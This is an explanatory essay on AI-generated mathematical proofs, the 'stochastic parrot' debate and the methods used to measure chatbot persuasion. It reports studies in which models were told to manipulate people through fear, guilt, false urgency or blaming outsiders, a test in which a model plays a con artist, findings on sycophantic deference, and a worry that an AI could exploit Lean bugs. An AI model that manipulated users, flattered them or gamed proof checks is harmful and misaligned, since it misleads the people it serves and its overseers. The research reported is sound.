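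On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI released another proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with Lean versions.

The theorem compares two quantities that anyone can calculate from a small square table of numbers, or matrix. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ, the permanent is:

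perm(A) = Σ a₁σ₍₁₎ · a₂σ₍₂₎ · … · aₙσ₍ₙ₎

The sum runs over every way, σ, of choosing one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

The number of products grows so fast that adding them up one by one soon becomes impractical. The determinant has shortcuts that need only as many additions and multiplications as a fixed power of n, such as n⁴. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's result that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0 and all large n. With logarithms to base 2, any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, no fixed power of n is enough.

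The models could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. A critic could still say the models recombined known ideas. Aaronson thinks both proofs use a difficult compression step and end with diagonalisation, a method mathematicians have used since the nineteenth century. But human mathematicians also build new proofs out of old methods. If "recombining" covers finding an argument that specialists had missed for more than forty years, a system can recombine and still understand. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked about the comparison with people by posting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender regards the post as an attempt to weaken a description that undermined his company's claims.

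The results have also contradicted specific predictions. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he concedes that he had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

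These successes clearly did not come from good writing. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) mentions complaints that the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 were badly written, but adds that people's early proofs are often messy too. One of the papers proved the unique games conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson posted a notice for a talk on the paper, which warns that it is not especially readable for human mathematicians. Anyone who can't follow the prose can check the Lean version of the proof.

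Proofs without a formal check are less dependable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results without Lean certificates have had to be retracted, but none with them. Lean has had bugs that allowed false proofs, and Aaronson wants the remaining ones fixed urgently because an AI could exploit them, though he saw no sign that this had happened. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that the 372 major open problems solved in OpenAI's October release were less than 10% of those it had tried.

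A defender of the critique can reply that the systems behind these proofs are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense. The Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora also stresses how much training has changed, but he concluded in a talk that the parrot description should have been dropped when GPT-4 arrived. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* describes the talk and gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that made repeated attempts at mathematical problems and learned from those graded correct. A grade carries information about whether an answer is right, which plain text prediction does not supply, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems that learn from more than form. The proofs therefore need not refute their argument, but the argument does not apply to current chatbots, whose developers use human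 ratings and other feedback in post-training.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A Lean proof is correct because of how its symbols are arranged, so a critic could accept all of these proofs and still deny that a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. But separating symbols from meaning is awkward in mathematics, because Bender and Koller describe arithmetic as an external world that language has to be interpreted into.

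The main philosophical reply comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and is wrong about what he discovered, can still talk about Peano because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

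Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. The training text was written by people who were talking about things, so a model that learned "Peano" from it may be connected to Peano through the same chain as everybody else. This distinguishes the model from Putnam's ant, whose trail looks like Churchill only by accident. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, because the octopus learned the word from people who handled them. The octopus could not identify a coconut if shown one, but Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he could not identify one either.

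Critics can answer that chains of this kind work because each speaker intends to use the word as others do. If a model has no intentions, it passes the word on without using it as a speaker does. The evidence of planning weakens this answer slightly, since a model that chooses the rhyme "rabbit" in advance has something that works like an aim, though one very different from wanting to tell somebody something.

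The externalist reply faces another difficulty. The words on a photocopied page have the right history and refer to whatever the original referred to, yet nobody thinks the photocopier understands them. So even if a language model's words do refer, that may reveal little about the model. This matters less for persuasion than it may seem to, because an internal causal model could supply what a persuader needs to know about vaccines whether or not philosophers agree that the language model's words refer.

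Bender, Gebru and colleagues also suggest judging whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. It is reasonable to demand this accountability of anyone who offers a persuasive chatbot to the public. But it is an odd criterion of meaning, because a company could satisfy it by accepting legal liability without changing the model.

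### Whether fluency misleads readers

Fluent text can mislead readers however much the system behind it understands. The 2021 paper describes a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Machine translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Nothing about the wording revealed the mistake. A translation program with a better model of the world would make fewer such errors, but people would probably check it less often, and the remaining errors would look just as natural.

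A chatbot may represent very accurately how vaccines work and still state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. Its users may also take a friendly manner as a sign that it cares about them, though even great skill in mathematics wouldn't show that it does. Bender argues in her encyclopedia article that chat interfaces strengthen such impressions by having programs take turns and call themselves "I". Evidence that models do more than recombine text doesn't answer this part of the critique, which is about how people interpret what they read.

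Bender, Gebru and colleagues sometimes go further and call a reader's comprehension of a model's text an illusion. This does not follow from how people read, because readers reconstruct the meaning of human writing in the same way, as Bender and Koller stress, and nobody calls that an illusion. The conclusion also needs the premise that the model meant nothing, which depends on the disputed claims about reference and intent.

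A reader can also get a good reason from a text even if nobody meant anything by it. Suppose a chatbot tells the man who blames his last flu vaccination for making him ill that the injected vaccine contains no live virus. He can understand the sentence from the conventional meaning of its words and check it with a pharmacist, which would give him a sound reason to change his mind, whatever was going on inside the model. He might instead agree because the reply sounded like something a doctor would say, which is the kind of case the critics have in mind.

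## How experiments with people measure belief change

To find out whether a chatbot changed someone's mind, researchers would need to know what that person would have believed without the conversation, which they can never observe. Instead they compare two large groups that differ only by chance and in whether they talked to the chatbot. Most steps in a persuasion experiment are meant either to keep the groups comparable or to get answers that reflect what people really think.

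### Issues and participants

The size of an effect depends partly on the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with champion debaters on ten British policy proposals, which the debaters had chosen as the ones they expected to argue best. The models' lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the proposals, so an experiment on a single issue could easily have given a misleading estimate. The lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards a proposal, perhaps because they had less room to move up the scale.

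Many experimenters publish which issues they will test, their sample size and their main analysis before collecting any data. This is called preregistration. If a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 issues, on average one will still show a statistically significant effect by chance, because the usual threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. Preregistration makes it hard for researchers to report only that issue.

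Averaging over several issues helps, but one issue can still drive the average. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models argue for eight real petitions. Participants could then click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had heard the arguments clicked 2.3 times more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

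Most of these experiments recruit people through paid survey websites such as Prolific. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that the median Prolific participant took 30 surveys a month, compared with 2 on a panel that recruits Americans at random. Researchers also pay participants to read arguments that they might otherwise scroll past. The experiments therefore estimate how arguments affect people who are paying attention, but a campaign would also want to know how many people would pay attention outside a study.

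### The starting belief

Researchers usually ask for people's opinions before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three answers on scales from 0 to 100. Asking beforehand is useful because people start with such different opinions. If support for a policy ranges from 5 to 95, a 9-point shift is hard to see in the final answers alone.

Researchers can estimate a message's effect more precisely by asking people the same question before and after it. If ρ is the correlation between the two answers, adjusting for the first leaves a share of 1 − ρ² of the variance in the second. At ρ = 0.8 that share is 0.36, so researchers need about 36% as many participants for the same precision. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended asking twice, after six experiments in which this did not significantly change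 the estimated effects.

Asking people for their views beforehand could still distort their later answers. The question might draw attention to one side of the issue, give away the purpose of the experiment or make people want to look consistent. Jordan and colleagues tested this by repeating six earlier political experiments with 13,163 Americans in three samples, randomly varying whether each person answered once or twice. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the estimated effect was smaller among people who answered twice. In the Prolific sample, for example, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for aid by 11.1 points out of 100 when the researchers asked only afterwards, and by 6.8 points when they also asked beforehand.

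Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments, because the extra precision usually matters more than the bias. In research on persuasive chatbots, the bias leads researchers to underestimate how persuasive the chatbot was rather than overestimate it.

### Random assignment

If participants could choose whether to talk to the chatbot, curious or open-minded people might choose it more often, and they might have changed their minds anyway. Experimenters therefore have a computer decide at random who talks to it. In a large sample, this makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

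Random assignment also deals with regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose researchers test a chatbot on opponents of a policy by recruiting only people who rate their support below 50, and the average rating is 40. Some of these people would normally answer about 55 but happened to give a lower number, perhaps because they had just read a hostile article. When asked again, they will tend to give higher ratings, and the average may rise to 42 even though nobody has argued for the policy. Without a control group, researchers would credit the chatbot with those 2 points. With random assignment, the control group's average rises by about the same amount, so researchers can remove the effect by subtracting that rise from the change in the chatbot group.

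The protection weakens if people leave early. If irritated opponents quit halfway through a persuasive conversation, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have. In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after the software matched them with a partner. In two of the experiments, the rate was lower for conversations with a model.

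The researchers used a method called Lee bounds to check whether different dropout rates could explain the models' lead over the human persuaders. If 97% of one group finish and 95% of the other, for example, the researchers discard about 2% of the fuller group, choosing the people whose answers most favour the conclusion, and recalculate the effect. The models were still more persuasive than the humans.

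During the conversation, experimenters try to keep everything equal except what they are studying. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model, and disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not send text written by a chatbot. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

### Participants who guess the aim

Someone who has just spent 14 minutes hearing reasons for a sugar tax can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether he has changed his mind, and he may move the slider to be helpful. Psychologists call clues to an experiment's purpose demand characteristics, and the distortions they cause demand effects. A control group does not remove this problem, because people who chatted about recycling have no reason to think they should become keener on the tax. Only the group that heard the arguments gives these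 helpful answers, so they add to the measured difference between the groups.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects by repeating five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites this finding and a possible explanation, that participants change their answers only if they notice the aim, want to comply and know how. In a persuasion experiment, knowing how is easy, because participants only have to agree with the chatbot.

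The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the possibility that demand effects look small because many participants barely read the survey. People who have typed replies to a chatbot for fifteen minutes have probably been paying attention, so results from short surveys may not carry over to chatbot experiments.

Researchers can also measure how much participants' desire to please affects their answers by deliberately increasing it. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) did this in seven experiments with standard laboratory games in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In a persuasion study, researchers would hint to some people that they hope for high answers and to others that they hope for low ones. Suppose that, depending on the hint, the average ranges from 50 to 54 in the chatbot group and from 42 to 44 in the control group.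 Even if the chatbot group had been trying to please the researchers and the control group had been doing the opposite, the effect would be at least 50 − 44 = 6 points.

In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that their impact is likely to be limited. Hackenburg and colleagues also have reason to doubt that politeness explains their results, because part of the models' effect was still detectable when they asked participants again five to ten months later, and participants would have little reason to keep up a polite answer for that long.

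### Measuring actions

Another safeguard is to ask people to do something that requires time, money or personal information. In the petition experiments, participants who wanted to sign had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. In the first experiment, people whom a model had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. Participants could still have signed to please the researchers, but signing took more effort than moving a slider.

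Actions are also worth measuring because beliefs may predict them poorly. The petition researchers compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between attitude change and signatures were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero.

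However, with so few versions to compare, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. The result for the eight strategies is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.8. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mostly among people who had, which is better evidence that the two outcomes differ. Getting signatures apparently depended largely on prompting people who already supported the petition.

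### Estimating the effect

Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression, a calculation that finds the equation that best fits the data. A simple version is:

Yᵢ = α + τTᵢ + βXᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is person i's final belief and Xᵢ is the starting belief. Tᵢ is 1 if the person talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 if not. The number β describes how strongly the final belief depends on the starting one, α is a constant, and εᵢ is whatever the equation fails to predict about that person. The effect of the chatbot is τ. For two groups, the estimate works out as:

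τ = (difference in average final belief) − β × (difference in average starting belief)

In the earlier example, the chatbot group moved from 40 to 52 and the control group from 40 to 43. The starting averages are equal, so τ = (52 − 43) − β × 0 = 9 points.

The regression is more useful when the groups start out slightly different. Suppose that by luck the chatbot group starts at 42 and ends at 53.6, while the controls again go from 40 to 43. Comparing only the final averages gives 10.6 points, which includes the chatbot group's 2-point head start. Comparing the changes gives 11.6 − 3 = 8.6 points, which assumes that the whole head start would have lasted. Some of it would probably have faded because of regression to the mean. If β is 0.8, 1.6 of the 2 points would have remained, and the regression gives 10.6 − 1.6 = 9 points.

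The estimate also needs a margin of error. If each group has 200 people, and the part of their answers that the equation can't predict has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 6 to 12 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues add terms to the equation that account for the issue and for how many conversations the participant had already had. They also allow for differences in how good persuaders are and how easily participants are persuaded. In the first experiment, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations. If the researchers had treated each conversation as if it had a different debater, they would have been too confident about how debaters in general perform.

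An average effect of 9 points might mean that everybody moved by 9, or that one person in five moved by 45 and nobody else moved. Some researchers therefore also report how many people changed sides. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to one of Hackenburg and colleagues' models, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

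### Choosing a comparison

The estimated effect depends just as much on what the control group does. In each of the invented examples in the table, both groups start at 40 and a chatbot moves its group to 52.

| What the control group gets | Control average afterwards | Estimated effect | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 10 | The whole experience of the persuasive chat |
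| A chat about an unrelated topic | 43 | 9 | The persuasive content, without the effect of chatting as such |
| A page of arguments | 47 | 5 | What the chatbot adds to a written case |
| A human persuader | 49 | 3 | The chatbot's advantage over that person |

An unrelated chat is a better control than no chat for isolating the effect of persuasion, because any pleasant chat with a chatbot might put people in an agreeable mood. But someone deciding whether to replace a leaflet with a chatbot needs a comparison with written arguments.

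In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models moved people about 13 points further than a non-political chat with a chatbot did, 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The members of the public had no time to prepare, and the best tenth won £10 each. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and prizes of up to £1,000. Reports that a model is "more persuasive than humans" mean little without details of who the humans were and what preparation and incentives they had.

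### Anthropic's 2024 study

An early experiment that Anthropic published in April 2024 is a clear example of a single-message design, in which people read one argument and cannot reply, though the models it tested are long out of date. The company chose 28 topics on which it thought people would not yet have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and against each. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over readers. Models wrote some of the arguments, and people wrote the others and could win a bonus for the most persuasive one.

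Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model tested, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those by human writers. The human arguments still had the highest average score, and the study may have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that the two were equally persuasive. The human writers were also not experts in persuasion.

The control group read arguments against facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed its ratings. This shows that participants were not simply choosing numbers at random or agreeing with whatever they read. But when people are asked twice, their ratings of an unfamiliar policy are likely to change more than their ratings of a settled fact. A better control group would have rated the same policy claims twice without reading an argument.

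The company warned that some participants may have exaggerated their change of mind to seem persuadable, and that others may have stuck close to their first answer. Most people either kept the same rating or raised it by one point. One point on the 1 to 7 scale equals nearly 17 points on a 100-point scale, so the scale cannot record small changes in a person's view.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

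*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies on manipulation, which covered three subjects each in Britain, the United States and India. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,603 considered a public policy, 3,309 an investment and 3,189 a health supplement.

In the policy task, participants gave their view on a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the financial task, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one of which was more effective but had a greater risk of side effects. The financial and health participants believed they were trying out a new AI platform, which made the real purpose harder to guess.

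The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three groups:

- **Explicit steering.** The model had instructions to move the participant towards a particular position and to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a position to argue for but no instruction to manipulate.
- **Static cards.** There was no model. Participants turned over six cards with short arguments or reviews that favoured a particular position.

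The researchers recorded two kinds of belief change. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started at the midpoint or on the side that the model or cards favoured, and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 out of 100 had to reach 80. A belief counted as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. These categories are easy to interpret but discard information. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a much larger move from 10 to 45 does not.

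Each task also included two measures of behaviour. The first asked participants to commit in principle, by signing a petition or agreeing to see a financial or health adviser. The second let them give up part of their bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or stake an extra bonus on their investment plan. The charities, petitions and products were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

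The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If 30 people in 100 flip after talking to a model, the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. If 20 in 100 flip after reading cards, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.71. A ratio of 1 would mean the model and the cards did equally well.

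An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. In the example, people who talked to the model were 1.5 times as likely to flip, but the odds ratio was 1.71. The gap widens as the event becomes more common. In the financial task, 65% of opponents flipped under explicit steering and 35% flipped after reading the cards. Opponents were therefore less than twice as likely to flip under steering, but the odds ratio is 3.44.

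Each cell in the results table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, followed by the odds ratio for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
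| Commitment in principle | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model clearly beat the cards at changing beliefs about policy and investments. Its advantage in getting people to act was smaller and less consistent. On policy, it got more signatures but not significantly more donations. In finance, it got people to stake more money but not to see an adviser. In the health task, it had no significant effect on behaviour, and when it wasn't instructed to manipulate people, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

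King writes that the model was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who already leaned the right way, compared with 17% for the financial cards. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened more of these beliefs about health (59%) than about investments (49%), even though its odds ratio against the cards was 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the strength of the cards may explain part of the difference between topics. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the financial cards as the views of analysts, and people may have found the reviews more convincing.

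Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy tasks, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards also varied by country.

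### Manipulative cues and success

DeepMind's researchers also tested whether manipulation made the model persuasive. They had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming a group of outsiders. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering, and in 8.8% when the persuading model had no instruction to manipulate. Yet explicit steering did not significantly increase belief change or action on policy questions.

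Instructions to manipulate made more difference in finance and health. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering in both domains, and flipped more beliefs in health. The researchers did not count manipulative cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the model succeeded by manipulating people or by arguing more forcefully.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Blaming outsiders and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more belief change. These correlations do not show that the cues caused the differences, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions but not the individual cues. For example, a model may appeal to fear mainly when a participant is already resisting. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the language model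 that produced them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

### Which ability moved the belief

Experiments that randomly assign people to talk to a model measure the combined effect of everything in the conversation. A 9-point effect could come from the model explaining the subject well, responding to what worried the listener, writing a lot very quickly or sounding confident. Asking people what convinced them helps only a little, because those who changed their minds may rate every aspect of the conversation highly.

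Experimenters can learn more by adding a group in which they change one feature of the model. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues made models write at about the length and speed of a debater. Replies fell from 294 words to 55, and the delay before each reply rose from under a second to about a minute and a half. The models' effect dropped by 4.2 points, which left them level with debaters who had practised against the unrestricted models. Length and speed together therefore accounted for much of the models' advantage. But the limit changed several things at once, since shorter replies hold fewer facts and slower ones give people more time to think of objections.

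A similar experiment could test whether the model adapts to its listener by showing some participants messages it had written for somebody else and measuring how much of the effect remained. Testing for a causal model of the subject is harder, because a chatbot that has one could send the same message as a chatbot that has memorised a leaflet, and the experiment would record the same change in belief.

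## Ratings, simulated listeners and tests of willingness to persuade

Experiments that measure belief change need hundreds or thousands of paid participants, and some of the most important ones would be unethical. For example, researchers could not responsibly let a chatbot try to talk people into joining a terrorist group. Researchers therefore also use cheaper measures. They ask readers to judge how persuasive a text is, have a model try to persuade another program, or record whether a model attempts persuasion at all.

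### Ratings and pairwise choices

The simplest of these measures is a rating. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) has a language model read a conversation and grade the persuader from 1 to 5. A persuader earns a 3 by giving reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and showing flexibility. These criteria describe how the persuader argued, so a persuader could meet them without changing the listener's opinion.

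Ratings are also hard to compare, because one reader's 5 may be another's 3. Many researchers instead show readers two texts and ask which is more persuasive. A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

p(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^θᵢ gives 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two strengths. Two equally strong texts each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the stronger text a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. With only two texts, if 73 out of 100 readers prefer one, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

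The Bradley–Terry model gives each text a single strength, which is a strong assumption because readers with different concerns may prefer different arguments. Suppose equal numbers of drivers, parents and shopkeepers compare three arguments for closing a town centre to cars. From best to worst, drivers rank them A, B, C, parents rank them B, C, A, and shopkeepers rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. When fitted to these choices, the model gives all three arguments the same strength, so it predicts a 50% chance for every pair instead of two thirds.

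The strengths are also purely relative. An argument can come first in a ranking of ten that change nobody's mind.

### Whether ratings predict belief change

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that both collected ratings of competing messages and measured the messages' actual effects. The message people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one only slightly more often than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to choose between two campaign adverts or decide which of two models is more persuasive.

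Some of the mismatch probably comes from the experiments rather than the ratings. Suppose one message truly moves people by 6 points and another by 5, and an experiment estimates each effect with a standard error of 1.5 points. The better message comes out ahead in only about 68% of experiments, so even perfect ratings would seem wrong about a third of the time. Ratings may therefore be better at separating good messages from terrible ones than at choosing between two good ones.

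Replacing human judges with a model does not solve this problem, because a model that perfectly reproduced people's judgements would also reproduce their mistakes about what changes minds. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on pairs of texts with 211 human verdicts and found 77% agreement. They also report that automated tests that score arguments tend to match human results well, while those that measure changes in belief or behaviour have a mixed record.

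### ChangeMyView

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView comes closer to recording real belief change. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, they answer it with the Greek letter delta (Δ). The delta is better evidence than a bystander's rating because the person whose opinion was challenged awards it. It is still imperfect, since posters have volunteered to be argued with, and a missing delta may only mean that the poster never read the reply.

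In 2024, OpenAI built a persuasion test from the forum. Models wrote replies to old posts, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of these and the original human replies. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen reply by the model would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, rather than a count of deltas. OpenAI's model o1 scored roughly 80% to 90%. This result measures how persuasive the replies seemed to evaluators, not whether they changed anyone's view. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out another limitation, which is that the persuader cannot tailor its message to the person judging it when one group supplies the context and another judges the replies.

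Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used the deltas themselves to check whether models react to arguments as people do. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies in which both answered the same post but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed "their" view. The researchers measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa:

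κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so random guessing would match the posters' decisions 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them about 59% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.18. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.08. One person's reaction is hard to predict, so even a good judge would make many errors.

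However, the models' errors followed a pattern. Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that added new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. Confident language helped persuade people but had no clear effect on the models' judgements. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They agreed with one another considerably more than any of them did with the posters, so a vote among several models would leave most of their shared bias in place.

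### Models that persuade other models

Chen and colleagues' models each read a single reply. Other tests let a persuader converse with a simulated target, a language model or program that stands in for the person to be persuaded. One of the best known is *Persuade Me If You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), in which one model argues for a claim over several turns and another reports how much it agrees. The claims include matters of opinion and misinformation.

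In their version of this test, Dementaviciute and colleagues score the persuader by the share of the available movement it achieves. For example, a target that starts at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 can rise by at most 3 steps, so if it ends at 4, the persuader scores 2/3. This keeps a persuader from losing points merely because its target already agreed.

The same conversations also show how easily each model is persuaded. Bozdag and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. A persuader's score therefore depends heavily on which model plays the target. OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests score what the target does instead of what it says it believes. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from the target. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the target to say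 a codeword without noticing the attempt.

Language models are often easier to persuade than a sensible person would be. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven models answer questions about language and then showed each one a dissenting model's answer and explanation. The models often changed their answers after a single exchange. Models that had answered almost perfectly consistently on their own were sometimes among the easiest to sway. The size of the change depended more on the listener's susceptibility than on the speaker's persuasiveness, which is a problem for a test meant to measure the speaker.

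A model that changes its answer may not have found the argument convincing. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models readily give up answers to questions with a definite solution when a user objects. Yet when shown the same two conflicting answers side by side and asked which was right, the models often chose correctly. This suggests that they were deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. People also sometimes agree out of politeness, which experimenters treat as a source of error, but deference may account for much of the score when the listener is simulated.

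*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users insisted on falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models mostly resisted, affirming the repeated claim in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. But the most pliable model gave way about 150 times as often as the least pliable, so a persuader's score could still depend heavily on which model it is trying to persuade.

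### PersuasionTrace

Researchers can check a simulated target by comparing it with real people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for making this comparison. Participants rated their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued the opposite side, and in most conversations participants rated the claim again after each GPT-5 message.

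The repeated ratings showed two patterns that a single before-and-after comparison would have hidden. About half of the people in this analysis hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The others moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back. Almost nobody changed by an amount close to the average for the whole group.

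Moore and colleagues also built a simulated target around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in the probability of one affects the others. Believing that short videos reduce attention span, for instance, makes it more likely that someone will think social media are making people stupid. The program handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and identifies which beliefs each one bears on.
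2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on how relevant the claim is and on whether this simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

The researchers compared this target with two ordinary language models told to play a person. One model's instructions also included the network. The table gives their main results.

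| Target | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Error in predicting a person's beliefs | Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80 | 0.151 | not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81 | 0.143 | 6th |
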